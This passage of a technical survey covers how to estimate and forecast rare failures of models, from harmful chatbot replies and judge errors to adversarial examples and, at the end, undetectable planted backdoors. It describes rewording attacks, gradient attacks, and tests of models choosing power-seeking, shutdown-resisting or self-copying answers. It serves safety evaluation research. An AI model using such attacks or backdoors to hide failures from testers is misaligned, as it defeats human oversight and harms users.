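A less ambitious use of the estimate would be as a training signal, without trusting it as a probability. An adversary would search for input distributions with a high estimated failure probability, and the developer would train the model to lower it. Matolcsi thinks simple versions of this are worth trying. However, training could also lower the estimate by exploiting its errors. The estimate would also barely reflect failures whose trigger is astronomically unlikely under every distribution the adversary constructs, such as the prime factors of the number RSA-2048.

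Wu and colleagues trained one small random network to imitate another by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less accurate as the weights stop being random. The ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of structure that training creates, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

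## Harmful replies at deployment scale

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, only the input was random, but a commercial chatbot normally samples its replies as well. A tester therefore has to measure both the distribution of prompts users send and the distribution of replies the model may give to each prompt.

The query risk of a prompt is the probability that a randomly sampled model reply to it is harmful. If prompts come from a reference distribution D, the failure probability p is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt gets a harmful reply, which equals the average query risk over D.

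Users send language models billions of prompts a day. If p is 10^-6, a billion prompts produce about 1,000 harmful replies on average. Bringing that average below one requires p below 10^-9. A zero-failure test of that tolerance takes 3 billion draws, and a person or program has to judge each reply.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured query risk for 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. They did not try to trick the models. For each request, they generated one greedy reply, made by choosing the most probable token at each step, and then 10,000 sampled replies. An automatic judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

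| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies can change which model looks safer. With fewer than about 1,000 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more replies it was the other way round.

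One harmful reply in 10,000 refutes the claim that the model always refuses the request, though it matters little to a person who asks once. Even if all 10,000 replies were harmless, they wouldn't prove the claim, because the query risk could still be as high as 3 × 10^-4 at 95% confidence.

### Fewer replies from a modified copy

Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make it refuse less often, drew replies from the copy and reweighted them to match the original model. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a query risk of around 10^-4. At that risk, 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

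The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on two models, with 20 leading questions for each behavior. Its advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison on harmful requests leaves out those for which plain sampling found no harmful replies, so it mostly checks query risks of 10^-4 and above. Some estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to confirm with any feasible amount of plain sampling. Like other importance sampling methods, this one can miss failures that the copy rarely produces. It also needs the model's weights. The tests covered only single prompts to models that don't reason before they answer.

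### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues then had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated query risk of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 × 10^-7 to 0.28.

Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy, but a check with plain sampling gave similar results. When each of 100 requests was sent to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times, 11% got at least one harmful reply with the original wording and 61% with the riskiest rewording. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

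Some rewordings change the meaning of the request. In one original prompt, a customer openly wants to trick a shop into a refund, and the reworded version leaves out the trick. Some of the increase may therefore come from requests that sound more innocent. Even so, a tester has to measure many prompts, because the query risk of one wording is a poor predictor of the risk when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

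### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Even a large evaluation contains far fewer prompts than a deployment, and the riskiest prompt in a billion is probably much riskier than the riskiest in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the risk of the riskiest prompt grows with the number of prompts.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form named after Emil Gumbel, and fit it as follows:

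1. Estimate the query risk q of each of m evaluation prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all prompts that score at least as high. For the i-th highest score this is about i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points.
4. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The formula in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)
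5. Convert the score back to a query risk, q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If we write the query risk as 10^-k, the straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides k by the same factor. Suppose one evaluation prompt in 100 has a query risk above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 10^-4. Then k falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a forecast of k = 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, or a query risk of 0.2%. The forecast is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts and 6.5% for a million.

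### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions.

They compared the results with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

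| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given query risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line is better but not very precise, since an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The straight line is also the safer of the two, because it underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

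In most of these experiments, "query risk" was the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact. This probability takes only one run of the model to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest risk from the evaluation. But this test went up to only 10,000 prompts, and its query risks were high enough to detect in a few hundred replies.

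They also tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose answers that involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 different system prompts. On questions where no evaluation prompt had raised the probability of such an answer above one half, the average forecast error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal forecast. These were multiple-choice questions, so the model may behave differently when it acts freely.

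The largest deployment in the main forecasts was 900 times the size of the evaluation. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues describe such forecasts as needing only slightly more extrapolation, but in another experiment their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

### Better estimates to forecast from

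Angell and colleagues propose using their estimates in such forecasts instead of the fixed sentences. As a first test, they randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests for evaluation and used them to predict how likely the rest were to include a request with a query risk above a given threshold τ. If a share F of the evaluation requests has a query risk of at most τ, the predicted probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F^n.

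The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the "unseen" set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. This formula also can't predict a query risk higher than any in the evaluation, so the straight line is used for that.

Dorman and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer replies without access to the weights. Their method cuts a reply at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule biased towards extreme replies. They repeat this many times at several strengths of bias, then correct for the bias to get the probabilities under the original model.

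Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for text that is unusually hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4 million plain samples, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. The researchers also checked its errors more thoroughly than is usual in the field. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the runs, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

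They suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that this works for harmful replies. Readability changes gradually, so the method can move towards extreme text in small steps. A judge that only labels replies "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't allow such small steps, so someone would first have to build a score that rises as a reply gets closer to being harmful.

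### When the riskiest prompts are of another kind

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may use models in new ways or adapt their prompts to the model. The assumption fails altogether when users search for prompts that produce harmful replies.

A forecast can fail even if the distribution of prompts stays the same. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of a million contains about 100. If the evaluation contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other prompts, and the line through them gives a forecast that is much too low.

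*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The query risk was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set and both came from a random split of the same prompts.

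The other premise is that the tail keeps its shape, so the line stays straight beyond the evaluation. Extreme value theory does not guarantee this. If the scores follow a bell curve, their maximum approaches the Gumbel form, but ln S still bends downwards and the forecast tends to be too high. If very high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast tends to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the usual way of assigning S to the ten highest scores raises forecasts, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

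They address this by training the model to fit the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and use the forecast's error as the training signal. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training set must still be large enough to include the rare kinds of prompt, so this method probably helps little with kinds that nobody has collected.

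### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an automatic judge recognises a share r of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The share of replies it flags is then

r·p + f·(1 − p).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* to measure how often Pinterest users see forbidden content. They note that false alarms dominate when violations are rare. The table shows the results for r = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 10^-4, which would be very good for a judge of free text.

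| True failure probability | Flagged replies per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10^-6 | 100.9 |
| 10^-5 | 109 |
| 10^-4 | 190 |

A model with a failure probability of 10^-6 is almost indistinguishable from one that never fails, because it produces only about one failure per million replies, while chance alone changes the number of flags per million by about 10 in either direction. Even a tester who knew f exactly would need about 500 million replies to tell the two models apart with reasonable confidence.

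In principle, a tester can subtract the false alarms by solving the formula for p, which gives p = (flagged share − f)/(r − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to this kind of correction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead raises the test's threshold from ε to f + (r − f)·ε, and estimates r and f from a small set of human-labelled replies.

At a tolerance of 10^-6, a small set of labelled replies is not enough to estimate f, the rate at which the judge flags harmless replies. If people label 10,000 replies as harmless and the judge flags one of them, the estimate of f is 10^-4, with a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. An error of 1% in that estimate is as large as the risk the tester wants to measure, and estimating f that precisely would take about 100 million labelled replies.

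Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. But false alarms can't easily explain the main result for the 313 requests. If every flag on Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, and the judge were equally likely to err on every request, f would be about 2 × 10^-5. At that rate, the judge would flag a reply to about 18% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, far below the observed 74%. For false alarms to explain the 74%, the judge would have to make many more mistakes on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

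The practical solution is to have people read the flagged replies. Three million draws at a false-alarm rate of 10^-4 produce about 300 flags, which a small team can check. If none of the flagged replies is harmful, the tester has shown with 95% confidence that r·p is at most 10^-6.

The judge also misses some harmful replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for customer-service-style agents that carry out transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. The judge flagged nothing in one set, and the paper concludes that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without human data. If the tester knows that r, the share of harmful replies the judge catches, is at least 0.2, three million draws without a confirmed failure still support a tolerance of 5 × 10^-6. But measuring r takes many harmful replies, and a nearly safe model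 rarely produces them. A modified copy of the model can supply them, though the judge may recognise the copy's harmful replies more easily than the original's.

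## Small failure probability against an adversary

Forecasts for deployed chatbots assume that users draw their prompts from the same distribution as the tester. Inferring safety in use from any relaxed claim requires this assumption, and an adversary will try to violate it.

### From a relaxed claim to safety in use

The argument for safety has three premises:

1. The failure probability p is at most ε under the reference distribution D.
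2. The inputs in actual use also come from D.
3. The number of uses, N, is small enough that Nε is small.

If the model fails on each use with probability at most ε, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is at most Nε, even if the uses are not independent. The model will therefore probably not fail in N uses if Nε is small. With ε = 10^-6, the chance of a failure in ten thousand uses is at most 1%.

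Testing and verification can establish premise 1, and premise 3 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is about the people and surroundings that supply the inputs, so no test of the model can support it.

### How far the guarantee transfers

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in use. The density ratio of an input x is Q(x)/D(x), which says how many times more likely x is in use than in testing. If the density ratio is at most M for every input, the failure probability in use is

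Q(F) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M·D(x) = M·p ≤ Mε,

where both sums run over the failing inputs. Nobody can prove a smaller bound from M and ε alone, because Q might make every failing input exactly M times as likely.

Suppose an adversary can fix some bits of the input to the 64-bit model, while the others remain uniformly random. Each fixed bit doubles M.

| Bits the adversary fixes | Density ratio M | Bound on failure in use for ε = 10^-6 |
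|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | none (above 100%) |

If the adversary fixes 20 bits, the bound is uninformative. The attack may still not work, since the adversary may have fixed the wrong bits. But if the model fails exactly when its first 20 bits are all 1, p is just under 10^-6, and an adversary who sets those bits causes a failure every time. If the adversary chooses all 64 bits, M is 2^64, and the bound is uninformative unless ε is so small that the relaxed claim is equivalent to the universal one.

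An adversary who chooses text controls far more than 20 bits. If the tester drew tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, an adversary who chose two of them would have an M of 10^10.

The bound also shows which relaxed claims hold against an adversary. A claim of the form "for every x, for most d" holds if the adversary chooses x and only chance determines d. A limit on the query risk of every prompt would be such a claim, because the user chooses the prompt but the system samples the reply at random.

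### Ordinary distribution shift

Inputs in actual use can differ from the test inputs even without an adversary. If prompts in one language make up 0.1% of the test and 5% of actual use, their density ratio is 50. If nothing else changes, a tolerance of 10^-6 on the test distribution then guarantees a failure probability of at most 5 × 10^-5 in use.

Small differences between testing and use multiply across the parts of an input. If an input has 100 independent parts, and each part has a value that is 10% more likely in use than in testing, the density ratio can reach 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The bound is then 1.4%.

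Real inputs usually include some of a kind that the tester almost never drew, so no useful M covers all of them. If u is the share of real inputs with a density ratio above M, the bound becomes Mε + u. With M = 50, ε = 10^-6 and u = 0.1%, u is twenty times as large as Mε, so reducing ε further would hardly help. Showing that u is below 10^-6 would take about 3 million real inputs, as many as the original test, with no density ratio above M among them.

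A change that people barely notice can greatly reduce an image classifier's accuracy, even if nobody designed the change to fool it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures. It classified 57% of pictures correctly when they added strong noise directly, but only 10% on the published benchmark files, which contain the same kind of noise but are JPEG-compressed.

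A model can also cause the shift. Anderson and colleagues describe predictions that guide decisions, which then change the situation the model learned from. They also describe controllers that learn by imitating an expert. A small mistake takes such a controller into a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. One response, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the data. This replaces premise 2 with the weaker premise that the real distribution lies within that distance.

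Testers can also widen D so that it gives some probability to more of the inputs they may have overlooked. The Alignment Research Center notes that the uniform distribution includes every catastrophic input, but that the ones it mostly produces may be unrealistic and make up a small fraction of those that matter in practice. It also suggests treating the red team, the people who search for failures before release, as a distribution. Their methods turn random choices into prompts, so one can ask how likely those methods are to succeed. This makes premise 2 more plausible for attackers who use the same methods. But if each attempt succeeds with probability 10^-6, ten thousand attackers making a thousand attempts each will succeed about ten times. Attackers may also have better methods than the red team, and once one publishes a working prompt, everyone else can copy it.

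### Blind search and guided search

An attacker who tries random inputs from D needs 1/p attempts on average, which is at least 1/ε. For ε = 10^-6, that is at least a million attempts, or about eleven and a half days at one per second. The tolerance therefore gives real protection against attackers who can only guess, especially if the service limits their attempts.

The tolerance sets no such minimum for an attacker who learns something from each attempt. Suppose the 64-bit model fails on exactly one input, and its output includes a score equal to the number of bits that match that input. Guessing would take about 9 × 10^18 attempts on average. An attacker who sees the score can flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that raises the score, and reach the failing input after at most 65 runs.

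Neural networks often provide this kind of guidance. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input value would affect the output. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack that Anderson and colleagues describe, moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but can run a gradient search on a different model and try the result on the target, because the same altered input often misleads several models trained on the same data.

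### A search after 20 million error-free tests

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of search on an artificial task. The network has to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The reference distribution is known exactly for this task, which is never the case for photographs.

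A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Its failure probability is therefore at most 1.5 × 10^-7 with 95% confidence by the zero-failure bound, well below a tolerance of 10^-6.

They then started at random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient for up to 1,000 steps. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search never left the sphere, so the test could in principle have drawn any of the errors it found.

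A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ α_i·z_i², where the z_i are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 weights α_i lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 weights were outside this range, yet the estimated failure probability was about 10^-20. (A figure in the paper gives 394 weights and 10^-11, apparently for another training run.) A random point has small values in all coordinates, so the sum depends on the average weight, which was within the range. An attacker can cause an error by choosing a point that lies almost entirely along one axis whose weight is outside the range.

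More training on the usual objective, average loss, does not necessarily remove such failures. Gilmer and colleagues started this network from weights that made no errors, and within 1,000 steps of this training it made errors that an attack could find.

### Why a small failure set can be close to almost everything

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality explains why errors so rare can be so close. Let x be a vector of independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let F be any set with probability p. The points within distance r of F then have a total probability of at least

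Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

For p = 10^-6, Φ⁻¹(p) is −4.75. At r = 4.75 the expression equals Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all points lie within 4.75 standard deviations of F, whatever its shape.

That distance is tiny compared with the length of a typical vector in many dimensions. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, the typical length is about 388, so a distance of 4.75 is about 1.2% of it.

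| Probability of the failure set | Distance that reaches half of all points | Distance that reaches 99% | First distance as a share of a typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3.09 | 5.42 | 0.8% |
| 10^-6 | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.2% |
| 10^-9 | 6.00 | 8.32 | 1.5% |
| 10^-12 | 7.03 | 9.36 | 1.8% |

Making failures a thousand times rarer, from 10^-6 to 10^-9, moves them only about a quarter further away.

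The extreme case is a half-space, such as all points whose first coordinate exceeds 4.75. Half of all points have a first coordinate above 0, so they can reach the half-space by moving at most 4.75 along that coordinate. The other 150,527 coordinates account for nearly all of a vector's length, but none of them has to change. Any other failure set with the same probability is within 4.75 of at least half of all points.

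The effect depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a typical vector has a length of about 1.7, and a distance of 4.75 is nearly three times that. The 64-bit model is an intermediate case. Harper's theorem, the corresponding result for bits, guarantees only that half of all inputs are within 19 bit flips of a failure set with probability 10^-6. If the failures are scattered at random, five flips are nearly always enough to reach one.

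The inequality shows that failures are close, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them. If the model fails when a cryptographic hash of its input starts with twenty zeros, there are failures near almost every input, but an attacker still has to guess. The inequality also requires p to be above zero. Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network learned the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can use a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for them that is nearly perfect even under attack.

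### The same formula in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry for defence. Suppose the base classifier gives a wrong answer to a share μ of the copies of an input x with added noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as x moves by less than −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within that same distance of an input that the base classifier gets wrong.

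For μ = 10^-6, both distances are 4.75σ. An attack on the smoothed classifier must move the input at least the distance given by the formula, while an attack on the base classifier at a typical noisy copy needs to move it at most that distance. The two results need separate proofs, but both are exact for a half-space, their shared extreme case, because moving a half-space by r towards x has the same effect as adding every point within r of it.

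The defence works because the developer draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the input. The attacker can move the centre of the noise but can't pick a particular noisy copy, so premise 2 is true of the noise by design.

### Errors in noise and distances to errors

Ford and colleagues tested whether trained image classifiers behave like the half-space case. For a linear classifier, an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 means that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 colour values, that noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

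The first experiment measured, for each test picture, the noise level at which a network was wrong 1% of the time, and used a gradient attack to find a nearby error. For several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the prediction for a linear classifier. The second experiment started from noisy pictures and compared the median distance to an error with the isoperimetric limit, which is the largest median distance that the error rate in noise allows. The median distance was close to this limit for all five networks.

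For noisy pictures, the only way to push errors much further away is to make them much rarer. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ to 4.65σ requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

The prediction is less reliable for individual clean pictures, where no theorem applies. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda for a miniature poodle. The half-space predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For handwritten digits, one network had become more robust to small changes without doing better on noisy images.

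### Images are not Gaussian

The theorems assume Gaussian vectors or points spread evenly over a sphere, which have the same spread in every direction. Pictures vary a lot in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most others. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to Gaussians with unequal spread. For Euclidean distance, r in the formula becomes r/s, where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. A failure set with probability 10^-6 may then be as far away as 4.75s.

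Gilmer and colleagues used handwritten digits to illustrate that when data varies more in some directions than in others, rare failures can be either far from other images or extremely close to them. A half-space along the direction of greatest variation contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the data doesn't force errors to be that close. A half-space along a direction of little variation had a probability of only 0.01%, but its average distance was 0.084.

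In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate from real data how many images must be close to a failure set of a given minimum probability. They searched among sets with at least that probability for one that is close to as few images as possible. When the change to each pixel value is limited, each candidate set is everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes and the amount of data grow together. In most settings, they found failure sets that were close to far fewer images than the best trained networks' errors were, and they concluded that geometry is not the only reason for the networks' weakness.

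Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and found even better sets. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 levels in every colour value, they raised the estimate of achievable robustness from about 82% to above 93%. The geometry of these images therefore forces at most about 7% of them to be that close to a failure. Nobody has trained a classifier with such a failure set, and finding such a classifier may be much harder than showing that the set exists.

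The measurements also can't cover failure sets with a probability of 10^-6, because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures. This gap matters little for the conclusion, since a smaller failure set doesn't have to be close to more pictures than a larger one.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, suggest another explanation. On an artificial visual task, they found adversarial errors almost everywhere, but 90% of them disappeared when the attack was limited to inputs the task could produce. Most of these errors therefore lay outside the reference distribution, and no amount of testing on samples from it would have revealed them. On the spheres, by contrast, the attack found errors on inputs that the distribution can produce.

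*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. That seems right, because for real images, the evidence that failures lie close to ordinary inputs comes from observing trained networks. The theorems show that a low failure probability does not rule this out.

### Training for most perturbations

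Adversarial training searches for the worst change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. This makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Several researchers have therefore tried to train for something between the average change and the worst one.

Rice and colleagues (2021) raise the loss under random changes to a power q, average it, and take the q-th root. When q = 1, this is the ordinary average, and as q grows, the largest losses count for more. Even in the limit of infinite q, the result doesn't depend on losses from any set of changes with probability zero, so when inputs are real numbers, a failure probability of exactly zero is still weaker than the universal claim.

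Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that q has no clear meaning and that the average is hard to compute during training. They instead set a share ρ and count a picture as a failure only if more than that share of random changes to it lead to a wrong answer. This claim has the form "most inputs, most perturbations". Their algorithm samples random changes to each picture, adjusts a threshold until about a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and trains the network on those losses.

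The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 levels in each colour value. The last column shows accuracy under a gradient attack.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Random changes | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.1% | 84.4% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
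| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method by Robey and colleagues is the best of the four under random changes and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. It is the worst under attack, slightly below ordinary training. On handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was 26.0%, compared with 94.5% for adversarial training.

This result is unsurprising given the density ratio. The algorithm minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of random changes. That average equals the highest average loss an adversary can cause with a density ratio of at most 1/ρ, which is 100 for ρ = 0.01. An adversary who decides only whether each of seven colour values goes up or down, and leaves everything else to chance, exceeds this limit with a density ratio of 2^7 = 128. The attack in the table chooses the change to all 3,072 values.

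Robey and colleagues also proved that, in a simple setting, requiring robustness to most changes barely raises the best achievable error. Two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and the changes are uniform over a ball of radius r. If the classifier may fail on a fixed fraction ρ > 0 of the changes, the best achievable error is higher than it would be without changes by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d, but this gap doesn't shrink if ρ = 0.

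This is again because a random change moves the input very little in any one direction. With 150,528 dimensions and ρ = 10^-6, the classifier has to allow for a movement of only about 1.2% of r towards the other class, while an adversary can move the full r in that direction. The relaxation is therefore both easy to satisfy and weak against attack.

A second theorem shows that, for any small ρ₀, there is a set of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) training examples, while learning at tolerance ρ₀ needs only a constant number. For ρ₀ = 10^-6 the logarithm is about 20, so the gap in this construction is modest. Robey and colleagues note that in other cases worst-case learning needs infinitely many examples.

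However, the relaxation does not always make learning easy. A finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible a set of classifiers is, guarantees that ordinary learning from examples works. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that it does not guarantee that worst-case robustness can be learned if the learner must return a classifier from the same set. Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved in 2023 that it does not guarantee this for robustness to most changes either, although it does for some other relaxations.

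*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates two arguments for the 2022 framework, neither of which changes the 0.7% figure. The arguments are that worst-case training is too conservative and that finding the worst change to an input is a hard optimisation problem.

### Threats that really are random

Many threats, such as sensor noise, dust on a lens and gusts of wind, do not involve an adversary searching for the most harmful input. Engineers can measure how often these occur. If D matches those measurements, premise 2 is reasonable and the relaxed claim is the right one to make.

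If nobody attacks the system, worst-case training increases errors. Under random changes, the adversarially trained network in the table is wrong on 15.8% of pictures, about two and a half times the 6.2% error rate of the network by Robey and colleagues. Adversarial training can also hurt in conditions it wasn't designed for. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified 55% of pictures correctly after a severe change in contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary one.

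Other fields have relaxed worst-case requirements with good results. Control engineers often require a constraint to hold with high probability instead of always, because a few rare events would otherwise determine the whole design. In computer science, smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm, is fast in practice although some versions take exponential time on specially constructed problems. A small random change to such a problem almost always makes it easy. The argument works because real problems rarely come from someone trying to slow the algorithm down.

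Measurements under random noise are useful even when attacks are the main concern. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that made gradients useless to attackers but didn't remove the errors. None of these defences improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test, which takes little compute, would have exposed them. A high error rate in noise is good evidence that an attacker can find errors nearby, but a low rate is only weak evidence of robustness to attack.

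## Hidden triggers that sampling cannot find

The errors on the spheres arose by accident during training, and anyone who could follow the gradient could find them. Someone who wants a model to fail only on command can hide the failures much better. Researchers call this hidden mechanism a backdoor, and the rare input pattern that activates it a trigger. If the trigger practically never occurs by chance, the model satisfies the relaxed claim at every tolerance anyone could test.

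### Failures that only a key can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model to decide loan applications. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

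In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from one that the honest training procedure would have produced. In the black-box version, the algorithm trying to detect the backdoor can only run the classifier on inputs of its choice, while in the white-box version it can also read the weights.

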